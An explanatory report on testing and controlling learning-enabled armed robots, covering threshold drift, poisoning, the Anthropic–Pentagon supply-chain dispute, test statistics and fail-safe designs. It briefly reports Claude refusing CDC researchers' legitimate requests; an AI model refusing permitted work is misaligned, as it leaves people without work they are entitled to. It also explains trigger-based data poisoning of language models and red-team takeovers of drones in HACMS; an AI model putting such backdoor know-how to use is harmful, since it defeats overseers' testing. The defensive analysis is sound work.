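Footage from a war is much harder to label than ordinary training pictures, which people can look at for as long as they like. Labelling one frame from every minute of OCHI's two million hours of footage, at ten seconds a frame, would take about 330,000 hours, or roughly 170 years of full-time work for one person.

It would be quicker to use the drone crews' actions, so that a program could label a vehicle "enemy" if a crew attacked it. But this label records what the crew believed, and a strike often destroys the evidence that would show whether they were right. Checking the wreck on foot may be impossible if it is in enemy-held territory.

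A system can also label its own training data. The prototype by Goodman and colleagues added images to its training data when the model had labelled them confidently. If such a model is right about 95% of the time when it is confident, every 1,000 images added this way include about 50 wrong labels. These tend to be mistakes the model was already making, so training on them makes it more confident in them.

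The missing labels may be worse. When a robot fails to detect an intruder, it sends no alert, so the operator has nothing to mark as wrong. Operators' marks therefore provide a lot of information about false alarms but almost none about misses, unless another sensor detected the intruder.

Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure accuracy directly on their live data because it had no labels, so they used several measures of the model's confidence instead. Confidence tended to fall when accuracy fell, but a model can be confidently wrong, especially if an enemy is trying to fool it.

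The retraining also had mixed results. When the digits' rotation changed slowly, the versions that quickly replaced old training data stayed accurate well outside their original range. Retraining made no significant difference when the rotation changed quickly. This counts against the military case for onboard learning, because an army would want it most when an enemy suddenly changes tactics. But the result comes from only three runs of each test on simple images, and a better method might do well where this one failed.

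### How new training erases old skills

Training a model on new data can make it worse at tasks it could already do. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the one-parameter model shows why it happens.

On summer nights a person's contrast with the ground is 0.5, so enough training raises *w* to 2.0, which gives the correct score of 2.0 × 0.5 = 1. In winter the ground is colder and the contrast rises to 1.0. The engineers retrain on winter images alone, and *w* falls to 1.0, which again gives a score of 1. When summer returns, a person with a contrast of 0.5 scores only 0.5, below the alert threshold of 0.80, so the robot no longer reports anybody. The training error didn't reveal the problem because it was measured only on winter images.

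Although one parameter can't fit both seasons, a real model has millions of them and can often handle both if engineers mix old images into the new training data. This is fairly easy at a base, but a robot that learns on board would have to carry the old images, and an enemy who captured the robot would get them too. Goodman and colleagues' design keeps a set of test images to check for forgetting, but it can detect only the loss of skills that those images cover.

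### A threshold that falls by itself

A feedback loop can develop even if the robot adjusts only one number. Suppose each depot robot tunes its own alert threshold, which starts at 0.80. An operator marks every alert as correct or wrong. The robot lowers the threshold by 0.005 after each alert marked correct and raises it by 0.02 after each one marked wrong.

The software lowers its alert threshold by 0.005 each time an operator marks an alert as correct and raises it by 0.02 each time an operator marks one as wrong. This rule is sensible if operators mark alerts honestly. If the threshold gets too low, false alarms increase, operators mark more alerts as wrong, and the threshold rises again. The changes cancel out when 80% of alerts are correct, because 0.8 × 0.005 equals 0.2 × 0.02.

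But the operators are busy, and clicking "correct" is the fastest way to clear the screen. Say that they mark 90% of alerts correct regardless of the truth. The average change per alert is then

0.9 × (−0.005) + 0.1 × 0.02 = −0.0025

After 60 alerts, the threshold has fallen by 0.15, to about 0.65. A farmer with a hoe who scores 0.70 now triggers an alert. If the robot uses the same threshold to choose targets under the midnight order, it would fire at him.

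The operators' marks don't stop the threshold from falling. As it drops, more figures exceed it, so alerts come faster and the operators have even less time to check them. The records would still look excellent, because the operators would mark 90% of alerts correct throughout. That figure may be realistic, since Feldman and colleagues describe how people who constantly use an automated system gradually come to trust it and turn their attention elsewhere.

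The six robots would also come to behave differently from one another. Even if the operators treated them all alike, chance would leave only about two thirds of such robots between 0.59 and 0.71 after 60 alerts. A robot at the quiet back fence with only six alerts would still be near 0.785. A soldier who has learned how close she can get to robot 4 before it reacts could be badly wrong about robot 5, although the two look identical and left the factory with the same software. Engineers would also learn less about the other robots from testing one.

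Sending every robot the same update from a base keeps their thresholds from drifting apart, but then all six share any flaw in the update. Feldman and colleagues recommend using several different models, because an enemy who understands one shared model could defeat every machine that uses it. Their argument supports differences that engineers choose and test. Thresholds that drift apart by accident give much less protection, since all six robots still run the same image model.

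### Data poisoning

An enemy can exploit any of these ways of learning. In the threshold example, ten false alarms in a row, each correctly marked as wrong, would raise the threshold from 0.80 to 1.00, and the robot would almost stop reporting people. Feldman and colleagues argue more generally that a more adaptable classifier is also easier to manipulate.

Data poisoning is an attack on a model's training data. A crude version makes the model worse at everything, which tests should reveal. A more careful attacker adds examples that link a rare trigger to one wrong output, so the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. For an image model, the trigger might be a particular mark on a vehicle. Tests that don't include the mark wouldn't reveal the problem.

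Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much bad data it takes to change a language model's behaviour. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, designed to make the models produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, but 100 did not work reliably.

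The number of documents needed to poison a model hardly grew with the model's size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's text. If a fixed number is enough, collecting more footage doesn't dilute the poison. Many people had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the data, which would make bigger collections safer. If that share were 1%, poisoning a collection of two million items would take 20,000 bad ones. The team found a similar pattern when they poisoned the later stage, in which developers adjust a finished model with a smaller set of data. That stage is closer to what an army does when it retrains a model.

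The experiment does not show that 250 doctored pictures would make an armed robot ignore a tank, because these models produced text and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. An attacker would also have to get the examples past whoever collects and checks the data. Such an attack is harder to rule out with battlefield footage than with studio photos, because the enemy appears in so much of the footage and can decide what the cameras record.

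Armies that start from a public model may also inherit its weaknesses. Feldman and colleagues point out that adapting a large model to a new task usually changes only a small part of it. An enemy can therefore download the original and look for inputs that fool both versions.

### Who can change or withdraw a supplier's model

When an army buys a trained model, the supplier has already made most of the choices that determine how it behaves. In a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, two US courts examined how much control the supplier keeps after the sale. The case concerned a language model, not software on a robot, and the model's permitted uses included offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The same question arises for any supplier of a weapon's software.

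The Pentagon's contract terms for Claude banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, and argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and a few days later Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

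Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also described a risk of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He later said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its restrictions.

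Anthropic replied that it couldn't do any of the things in the first warning. Once it provides a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. It also can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone installs it. The bans on the two uses were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

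The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this account on 27 August and noted that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access. The court found the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It also found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

In the separate Washington case, however, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued (*Order*, 2026). The judges noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates and that Claude had built-in safeguards against uses the company considered harmful. They asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

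On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed.

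The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

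The two courts reached different verdicts but are closer on the technical question, since neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to access a deployed model. The remaining risk is that a supplier could train a model to refuse certain requests or put something unwanted into the next version. The Pentagon cited a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and said that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and the California court found no sign that anyone had caused it on purpose.

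The case suggests that a supplier's influence before delivery matters more than any remote control afterwards. The Pentagon can test for refusals, but it can't try every request a soldier might make. The supplier can also decline to provide the next version, which would leave the customer with a model that slowly goes out of date. A supplier has even more power over a model that runs on its own servers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use, whereas the monitoring in Claude Gov can't intervene and doesn't send its results to Anthropic.

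So far the customer has been the one to withdraw the model. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems. Any model that replaces Claude will have different parameters and answer some requests differently, so this decision also changes how the software behaves.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit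 Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) predicted two days later in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its contracts under the law that the appeals court considered, while the California court's injunction still blocks the other designation.

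## Why tests done before deployment stop being valid

If the Pentagon replaces Claude with another model, it will learn very little about the replacement from its earlier tests of Claude. Changing a single number can also make test results obsolete. When the maintenance team lowered the depot robots' firing threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, every trial in which a robot had held its fire at a score of 0.85 became out of date, because the robots would now fire at that score.

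### What the tests establish

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of producing evidence that a system does what it should. Testing means running the robot and recording the results, and evaluation means judging whether those results are good enough. Verification checks whether the robot meets its written specification, and validation checks whether meeting that specification is enough to do the job. For example, if the specification only requires the robot to reliably detect a standing person at 200 metres, the robot could pass verification but fail validation because it misses intruders who crawl.

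GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that the US military divides its tests by purpose. In developmental tests, contractors and the government look for faults in the design. In operational tests, held before full production or deployment, the government checks whether the system works in realistic conditions. Live-fire tests measure how well a system configured for combat survives attack and how much damage it does.

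To apply the test results to robot 4, the depot commander has to assume that she is using the same system the testers examined and that the test conditions resemble those at the depot.

A software update breaks the first assumption, and updates can now reach weapons during an operation. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert report in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the US Navy updated the Aegis combat software at sea in 2024. Onboard learning breaks the assumption again with every adjustment, and differently on each robot. A new data feed can break both assumptions. If the depot robots start receiving tracks from an allied drone, their software has to handle a kind of input it never received on the test range, with errors the testers never measured.

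The second assumption can also fail when nobody has changed anything in the robots. Suppose the robots wrongly decide to fire in 1 in 10,000 encounters with the mix of people on the range. Then a road closure sends farm workers through the depot at night. They make up 2% of encounters, and the robots mistake 5% of them for armed intruders. The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0011

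or about 1 in 900, eleven times the tested rate. This is why Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that a model's accuracy on test data can give too much confidence, especially where an enemy is active.

### How many trials it takes

Requiring a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 per encounter is not excessive. If each of the six robots encounters 20 people a day while its gun is armed, the group has 120 encounters a day. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would wrongly open fire about once every 83 days.

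The calculation used for the rocket termination systems also works here. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than *p*, testers need *n* independent trials without a failure, where

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the test requires 29,956 trials. At ten minutes per trial, including the time to put the actors back in their places, one range working day and night would need about 208 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 trials, or 329 days.

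An army that updates its robots every week would be about 30 versions ahead by the time the testers finished. If they tested only the current version, they could run 1,008 trials before the next one arrived. A week without failures would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 340, so they couldn't rule out one wrong decision to fire at the depot every three days.

Thirty ranges could finish the testing in a week, but only if their trials were independent. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways. Thirty robots that see the same actor in the same coat will probably all make the same decision. If every scene appears ten times and the robots get it right either every time or never, 30,000 trials give only as much information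 as 3,000, which is enough to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Testers also have to choose which situations to test. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether the person is carrying a tool, give more than a million combinations, and testing each for ten minutes would take about 20 years. Sparrow and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon, argue that autonomous systems can face too many situations for testers to cover even a representative sample. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur in use.

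Sparrow and colleagues say ordinary testing works well for automatic devices that compare a few readings with a limit, such as anti-lock brakes. The timer in the depot robots' fail-safe unit is similarly simple, but the image model would need many more trials.

### Simulation

A computer that simulates one encounter a second could finish 30,000 in a little over eight hours. Engineers can also check the simulator against real trials once and then use it for many versions of the robots' software, as long as the conditions it represents stay much the same.

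A simulator can reveal a fault only if it reproduces whatever makes the real robot fail. Suppose a wet poncho looks like a rifle on the thermal camera in 1 in 1,000 real encounters. If the simulator doesn't draw wet ponchos correctly, a billion simulated encounters would not reveal the fault. Schmidt and colleagues warn that simulators can create false confidence unless engineers validate them. They give the example of the F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment, which eventually allowed testers to run combat scenarios too dangerous or expensive for an open range, but whose development showed how hard it is to build a simulation that decision-makers can trust. They conclude that simulation can't yet fully replace real trials.

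The US Navy has not settled how to divide the work between digital and live testing. GAO recommended that it make a cohesive plan for investing in digital test infrastructure, and the Navy agreed. It partly agreed with another recommendation, to decide whether to keep the testing capability its self-defence test ship provides.

### Repeating old tests

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has broken. For an image model, much of this takes little work, because a computer can run the new version on thousands of stored pictures overnight. It would suit the depot's threshold change well, because the engineers would get a list of every figure in the stored pictures that the robots used to ignore and would now treat as a target.

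Testing an update on stored cases covers only the situations in the collection. If an update introduces a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 encounters, the chance that none of 1,000 randomly chosen stored cases triggers it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 encounters, the chance is about 90%. Engineers who see the same cases every week also tend to adjust the software until it passes them, so some cases need to stay hidden from the people who write the updates.

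Stored pictures have another limit when the software controls movement. If the new version would have turned robot 4 left, a recording of what its camera saw on the right does not help predict what would have happened next.

Onboard learning makes regression testing much harder because each of the six robots would need its own tests, and the results would start to go out of date when that robot resumed learning. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) conclude that such systems need periodic regression testing and a way to predict how learning will change them. Traditional testing has no method for making that prediction because it only measures a system as it is at the time of the test.

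### Testing parts separately

If an update replaces only the image model, it seems reasonable to test the new model without retesting the brakes. This saves a lot of work, and it is safe if the parts affect each other only in ways the engineers know about.

Suppose the new image model is better than the old one at ranking armed people above unarmed people, which is what its test measures, but also scores everybody 0.05 higher. A farmer with a hoe who used to score 0.77 now scores 0.82, above the firing threshold of 0.80. The system now selects the farmer as a target, even though the model passed its test and the threshold software has not changed.

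Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) explain in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that an error in one linked component can set off errors in others, which are hard to trace back because the effects are not always direct or proportional. Their list of components includes external networks and users' inputs, so a thorough test of robot 4 would have to include the control room. Testing parts separately is still a good way to find faults early, but the army also needs some tests of the whole system after each change.

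### Limiting the size of a change

Small changes in parameters can cause large changes in behaviour, so it would not be reassuring if the maintenance team promised that each update would change every parameter only slightly, if at all.

One reason is that tiny changes to a model's many parameters can add up to a large change in its output. Imagine a simple model that measures 10,000 features of an image, multiplies each by its own parameter and adds up the results. If every feature equals 1 and every parameter rises by 0.00001, the score rises by 0.1, so an image that scored 0.75 now scores 0.85.

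The threshold then turns a gradual change in the score into an abrupt change in action, so the robot holds its fire at 0.799 but shoots at 0.801. Movement can also magnify a small difference, since a robot that turns slightly further may see a different person and react to them instead.

A large change in a model's parameters can also leave its behaviour unchanged. A trained model contains many small units that each compute a number and pass it on. If engineers swap two similar units along with all their connections, many entries in the list of parameters change but every output stays exactly the same. The size of a change in parameters is therefore a poor guide to the size of its effects.

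A limit on changes in behaviour would be more useful. The team could run the old and new versions on the same stored images and reject any update that alters more than 0.1% of the decisions. But if people carrying tools at dusk make up 0.1% of the images, an update could get every one of them wrong and still pass. Small changes also add up. The self-adjusting threshold described earlier fell by 0.15 in 60 alerts without moving more than 0.02 at a time, so engineers should compare each version with the last one they tested fully, as well as with last week's.

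### Monitoring after release

Many software companies release an update, watch for problems and reverse it if necessary. This works only if somebody notices the failures and the early ones do little harm.

Neither assumption fits an armed robot well. The six depot robots have 840 encounters a week. If an update makes them wrongly open fire in 1 in 1,000 encounters, there is a 43% chance that they make no such mistake before the next weekly update, and the fault may go unnoticed. An army with 600 such robots would have 84,000 encounters a week, which is plenty of data, but even at the target rate of 1 in 10,000, its robots would wrongly open fire about eight times a week while collecting it.

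Engineers can avoid that cost by running the new version in the background. The old version keeps control of the robot while the new one receives the same images, and a program records what it would have done. Wherever the two agree, the new version is wrong only if the old one is wrong too. So

errors of the new version ≤ errors of the old version + disagreements where the new version is wrong

This lets engineers reuse some of their old evidence. If the two versions disagree in 1% of the 84,000 encounters, people need to check only those 840 cases.

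This is probably the most promising way for a large army to reduce retesting, but it has limits. The old version's error rate must still hold in current conditions, and somebody must be able to find out which version was right in each disagreement, which is often impossible in combat. The six depot robots alone would need about 36 weeks to reach 30,000 encounters. The background version also receives data only from where the old version directs the sensors. With onboard learning, there is no fixed new version to compare.

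### Assurance cases

No single method is enough, so engineers in other dangerous fields combine several. Sparrow and colleagues note that the military deploys explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in ten million, although nobody could confirm such rates by trial. They recommend the same approach for autonomous systems. An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a safety claim into smaller statements and gives the evidence for each.

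For the depot robots, the main claim might be that under the midnight order they wrongly fire in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. Before Tuesday's update, a short version of the case could look like this:

| Statement | Evidence | Changes that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robots don't mistake unarmed people for targets | 30,000 trials in which no unarmed person scored 0.90 or more | A new model or a lower threshold |
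| They fire only at people inside the fence | Position tests on the range and a surveyed map | A moved fence, a new receiver or spoofing |
| They stop when the commander recalls them | 2,995 recalls in a row without a failure | New radio software or jamming |
| The trials resemble the depot | A comparison of test scenes with a month of camera footage | A new season or a change in who passes the gate |

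The lower threshold undermines the first statement. If the testers kept the scores, they can count how many unarmed people scored between 0.80 and 0.90 instead of repeating the trials. If there were 12, the measured failure rate is now 12 in 30,000, or 1 in 2,500, and the main claim is false. The evidence about the fence and the recalls still holds if the update changed nothing else, which engineers can check by comparing the old and new files. If the team had replaced the whole image model, the old scores would be useless and the testers would have to start the trials again.

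An assurance case can therefore save a lot of work by showing which evidence is no longer valid. But it covers only the statements its writers listed. If the team connects the robots to an allied drone's tracks, all four rows may seem unaffected, although the case now needs a fifth row about whether those tracks are correct. The writers may overlook this gap, especially if their job is to get the robot approved.

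Some parts of a case can use stronger evidence than trials. Haugh and colleagues describe formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a certain property, for example that a weapon can't fire while its turret is turning. Such a proof covers every situation, but current methods work only for fairly small systems, and any change may invalidate the proof until engineers redo it. Formal methods therefore suit a simple fail-safe unit that rarely changes better than an image model that is updated weekly.

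### What assessors found missing in US practice

In 2018, Haugh and colleagues listed ten difficulties in testing autonomous systems, including changes after fielding and the need to check training data. They found that academic research relevant to defence was concentrated on formal methods. Testers also lacked good tools for examining how a system makes decisions. Without such tools, if robot 4 aims at a farmer, testers may not be able to tell whether it failed to recognise him or recognised him correctly and then chose the wrong action.

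Control of updates still appears to be weak eight years later. Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, found that the Pentagon's routes for buying weapons often have no way to manage updates to autonomous software or track which version is in use. They also found no structured way to write down and test what a system must never do. Ordinary requirements describe what a system must do, such as detect an intruder within ten seconds, and a tester can watch it succeed. A prohibition such as "never fire at a person outside the fence" is harder to test, because no number of successful trials can prove that the system will always obey it. Fasano and Silva want systems retested against a fixed set of such prohibitions after every update.

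The thesis reviews documents and cases, mostly about undersea vehicles, and includes no original tests, but GAO audits are consistent with its conclusions. GAO reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon's test policies for its main buying routes largely failed to require repeated rounds of testing during development or the use of digital twins, which are detailed software models of a particular system. The policies for software and urgent purchases were somewhat better. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Two Democratic members of Congress wrote in a letter that the department had not addressed any of the 13 by 12 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

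Schmidt and colleagues cite a 2024 Defense Science Board study that found a growing gap between the speed of fielding and the speed of testing. They support faster updates and want automated tests and independent oversight to grow with them.

The Pentagon also has too few people working on its own guidance. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found the division in charge of responsible AI use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured.

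### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lost most of its civilian posts in 2025. In a 27 May memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025).

Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cut. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, while the breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Vacant posts may explain part of the difference. Depending on the starting figure, the order removed between 63% and 76% of the civilian posts.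 The total had risen to 45 by January 2026.

The recovery was uneven. Cyber assessment fell from ten posts to five, then returned to nine. Land warfare, which would presumably cover armed ground robots, fell from 19 posts to four and had only five in January.

The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. Based on GAO's breakdown, the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about three to nearly four. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's faster buying route. The order also ended contractor support, including work by IDA, which manages the Pentagon's test data, and staff had trouble accessing those data for about two months.

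Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

This argument has some force, because soldiers who wait years for a robot have to do its dangerous work themselves. In June 2025, GAO found that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. But GAO also argues that when tests reveal problems late, the usual cause is an unrealistic plan. Cutting testers doesn't fix such a plan, and it makes it more likely that soldiers will discover the fault instead. The letter from Congress, which opposes the cuts, says the department had not supplied any analysis to justify them by May 2026.

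GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It warned that weapons with undocumented faults could reach soldiers, but did not identify a case in which this had happened.

Such a case would now be harder for outsiders to find. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers need a Defense Department access card to open them. A department official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but independent engineers have also lost their easiest way to check what the office tested and found.

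## Designs that limit what connected and learning parts can do

An army that updates the depot robots' image model every week can't fully retest it each time. Engineers can instead use a second, simpler part that seldom changes, such as a fail-safe unit, to limit what the model can do. If the fail-safe unit keeps robot 4 inside the fence, a bad update to the image model can't send the robot onto the public road, and the old tests of the fence limit stay valid. But this works only if nobody can change the fail-safe unit through the network or the model.

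### Separating the fail-safe unit

The depot's fail-safe unit has its own circuit board but uses the robot's main radio. It would be safer with its own processor, battery and radio receiver.

The unit has its own processor and memory, so it keeps running if the main computer crashes, and an intruder on the main computer can't rewrite its timer. It also needs its own battery, because the main computer might otherwise be able to switch it off. The firing circuit should stay open unless the unit supplies a steady current, so that the gun can't fire if the battery dies. A second receiver, with its own frequency and key, can receive a recall when the main radio has failed, and a jammer has to cover both frequencies to block it.

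None of this helps if the main computer has another way to fire the gun. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) make "no bypass" a condition of their proof in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper on safety checks for learned controllers. At the depot, a forgotten test connector between the main computer and the firing circuit would break this condition. Ancel et al. (2024) describe a NASA flight-test design for drones that follows a similar principle, in which safety functions run independently of the autopilot.

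Separation gives little protection against faults that both parts share, such as false signals to a common satellite receiver. A second copy of the main computer would have the same design faults, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason to use a backup that works differently.

### One-way links

A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in only one direction because it has no hardware for the other. A common version has a light source at one end of a glass fibre and a light sensor at the other. Since the sending end has no sensor, no software fault or stolen password can make data flow back. A firewall gives a weaker guarantee because someone can change its rules.

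The fail-safe unit could send its nightly health report to the main radio over an outward-only link, so that an intruder who controlled the radio couldn't reach the unit. The intruder could still replace "cut-off switch stuck" with "all well", so the unit should sign its reports. Because the unit gets no confirmation that a report arrived, the commander has to treat a missing report as a fault and send someone to check the unit.

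A link that only carries data into the unit stops secrets from leaking out, but it lets in false orders as easily as true ones. Operators need some inward path to recall the unit, so the unit also has to check what it receives.

### Signed orders and updates

To sign a recall, the control room's computer condenses the message into a short number, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a single character. It uses its secret key to calculate a signature from the hash. The fail-safe unit calculates the hash of the message it received and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. The public key can't produce signatures, so an enemy who captures robot 4 can't use its key to forge orders to the other five. If all six robots and the control room shared one secret key, an enemy who captured any robot could use that key to forge orders to the rest.

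The unit also needs the message-number check that already stops the main computer from repeating an old order. It has to retain the last number it accepted during a power cut, or it could accept any old order again after the battery is disconnected.

Numbering doesn't protect against delay. If an enemy blocks an order and releases it an hour later, its number will still be new to the unit. The control room can put an expiry time inside the signed message, but then the unit needs a reliable clock, and a clock that runs fast would make it reject genuine recalls. A late recall only makes the robots safer or less useful, so a designer might reasonably put expiry times on everything except recalls.

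Software updates need version numbers for the same reason. Without them, an intruder could reinstall an old, properly signed version with a known fault. The army could also require two signatures, one from the supplier and one from its own test team, so that an intruder at only one of them couldn't install anything. But signatures don't show that an update is a good idea, since the supplier and the test team could both have signed the depot's lower firing threshold.

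Signing also does not stop an intruder who already controls the console. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues concluded in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018) that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" for a stolen identity.

### A short list of accepted messages

The designers can limit what a stolen key is worth by giving the fail-safe unit very few messages to accept. Suppose it accepts only these three:

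- Stop.
- Cut power to the gun at an earlier time, given in whole minutes.
- Add a circle where the robot may not fire, with one of 10,000 possible centres and one of four sizes.

The unit accepts at most 41,441 different messages: one "stop" message, 1,440 times of day and 40,000 circles. A test computer that tries one a second can try them all in about 11.5 hours, whereas nobody could try every possible map file. The unit can drop any other message without interpreting it, so an intruder has far fewer chances to trigger a hidden fault.

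Some faults appear only after a particular sequence of messages, and these are harder to rule out. There are about 1.7 billion ordered pairs of messages, so testing one pair per second would take 54 years.

All three messages follow the earlier rule that outside messages may only restrict the robot, so someone who stole the key used to send them could disarm the depot's robots but not extend their permission to fire. However, a soldier must walk to each robot with a physical key to cancel a mistaken stop. That takes minutes at the depot but might be impossible in daylight for a robot between two front lines.

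### DARPA's HACMS experiment

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017, is the most thorough public test of separation, message checking and short message lists. Its aircraft team worked on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Neither was armed in the tests.

Professional attackers first had six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles, including documents and source code, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Cofer and colleagues report that the attackers got into the helicopter's software within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they could have crashed the helicopter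 or flown it wherever they liked.

The engineers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases. In the final design, each aircraft had a flight computer, which kept it in the air, and a mission computer, which exchanged messages with the ground station and ran the camera. They installed seL4, a microkernel, on the mission computer. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and it controls which programs can reach which memory and devices. The developers of seL4 had produced a computer-checked mathematical proof that its 10,000 lines of code do what the specification requires.

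The microkernel divided the mission computer into partitions that could exchange data only through channels the engineers had defined. The camera software stayed on Linux, an ordinary operating system, in its own partition. The engineers expected that partition to have security holes and concentrated on containing them.

They also rewrote the quadcopter's flight control software and the helicopter's critical control and communication functions in a language that prevents many common memory errors. The rebuilt quadcopter dropped every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and even an attacker with credentials could send only a fairly small set of messages.

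The attackers returned after each phase and still had the source code. After the first phase, they spent six weeks trying to break into the quadcopter by radio and failed. In the second phase, the programme gave them administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into the camera, but they couldn't get out of the partition. During one flight they completely destroyed the vision software, but the quadcopter's essential flight functions kept working.

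The helicopter faced two attacks from inside its own supply and maintenance system: a virus on a compromised USB device, and altered camera software designed to change the helicopter's route. In February 2017, it flew over Arizona under such attacks, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. Fisher and colleagues report that neither kind of attack could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

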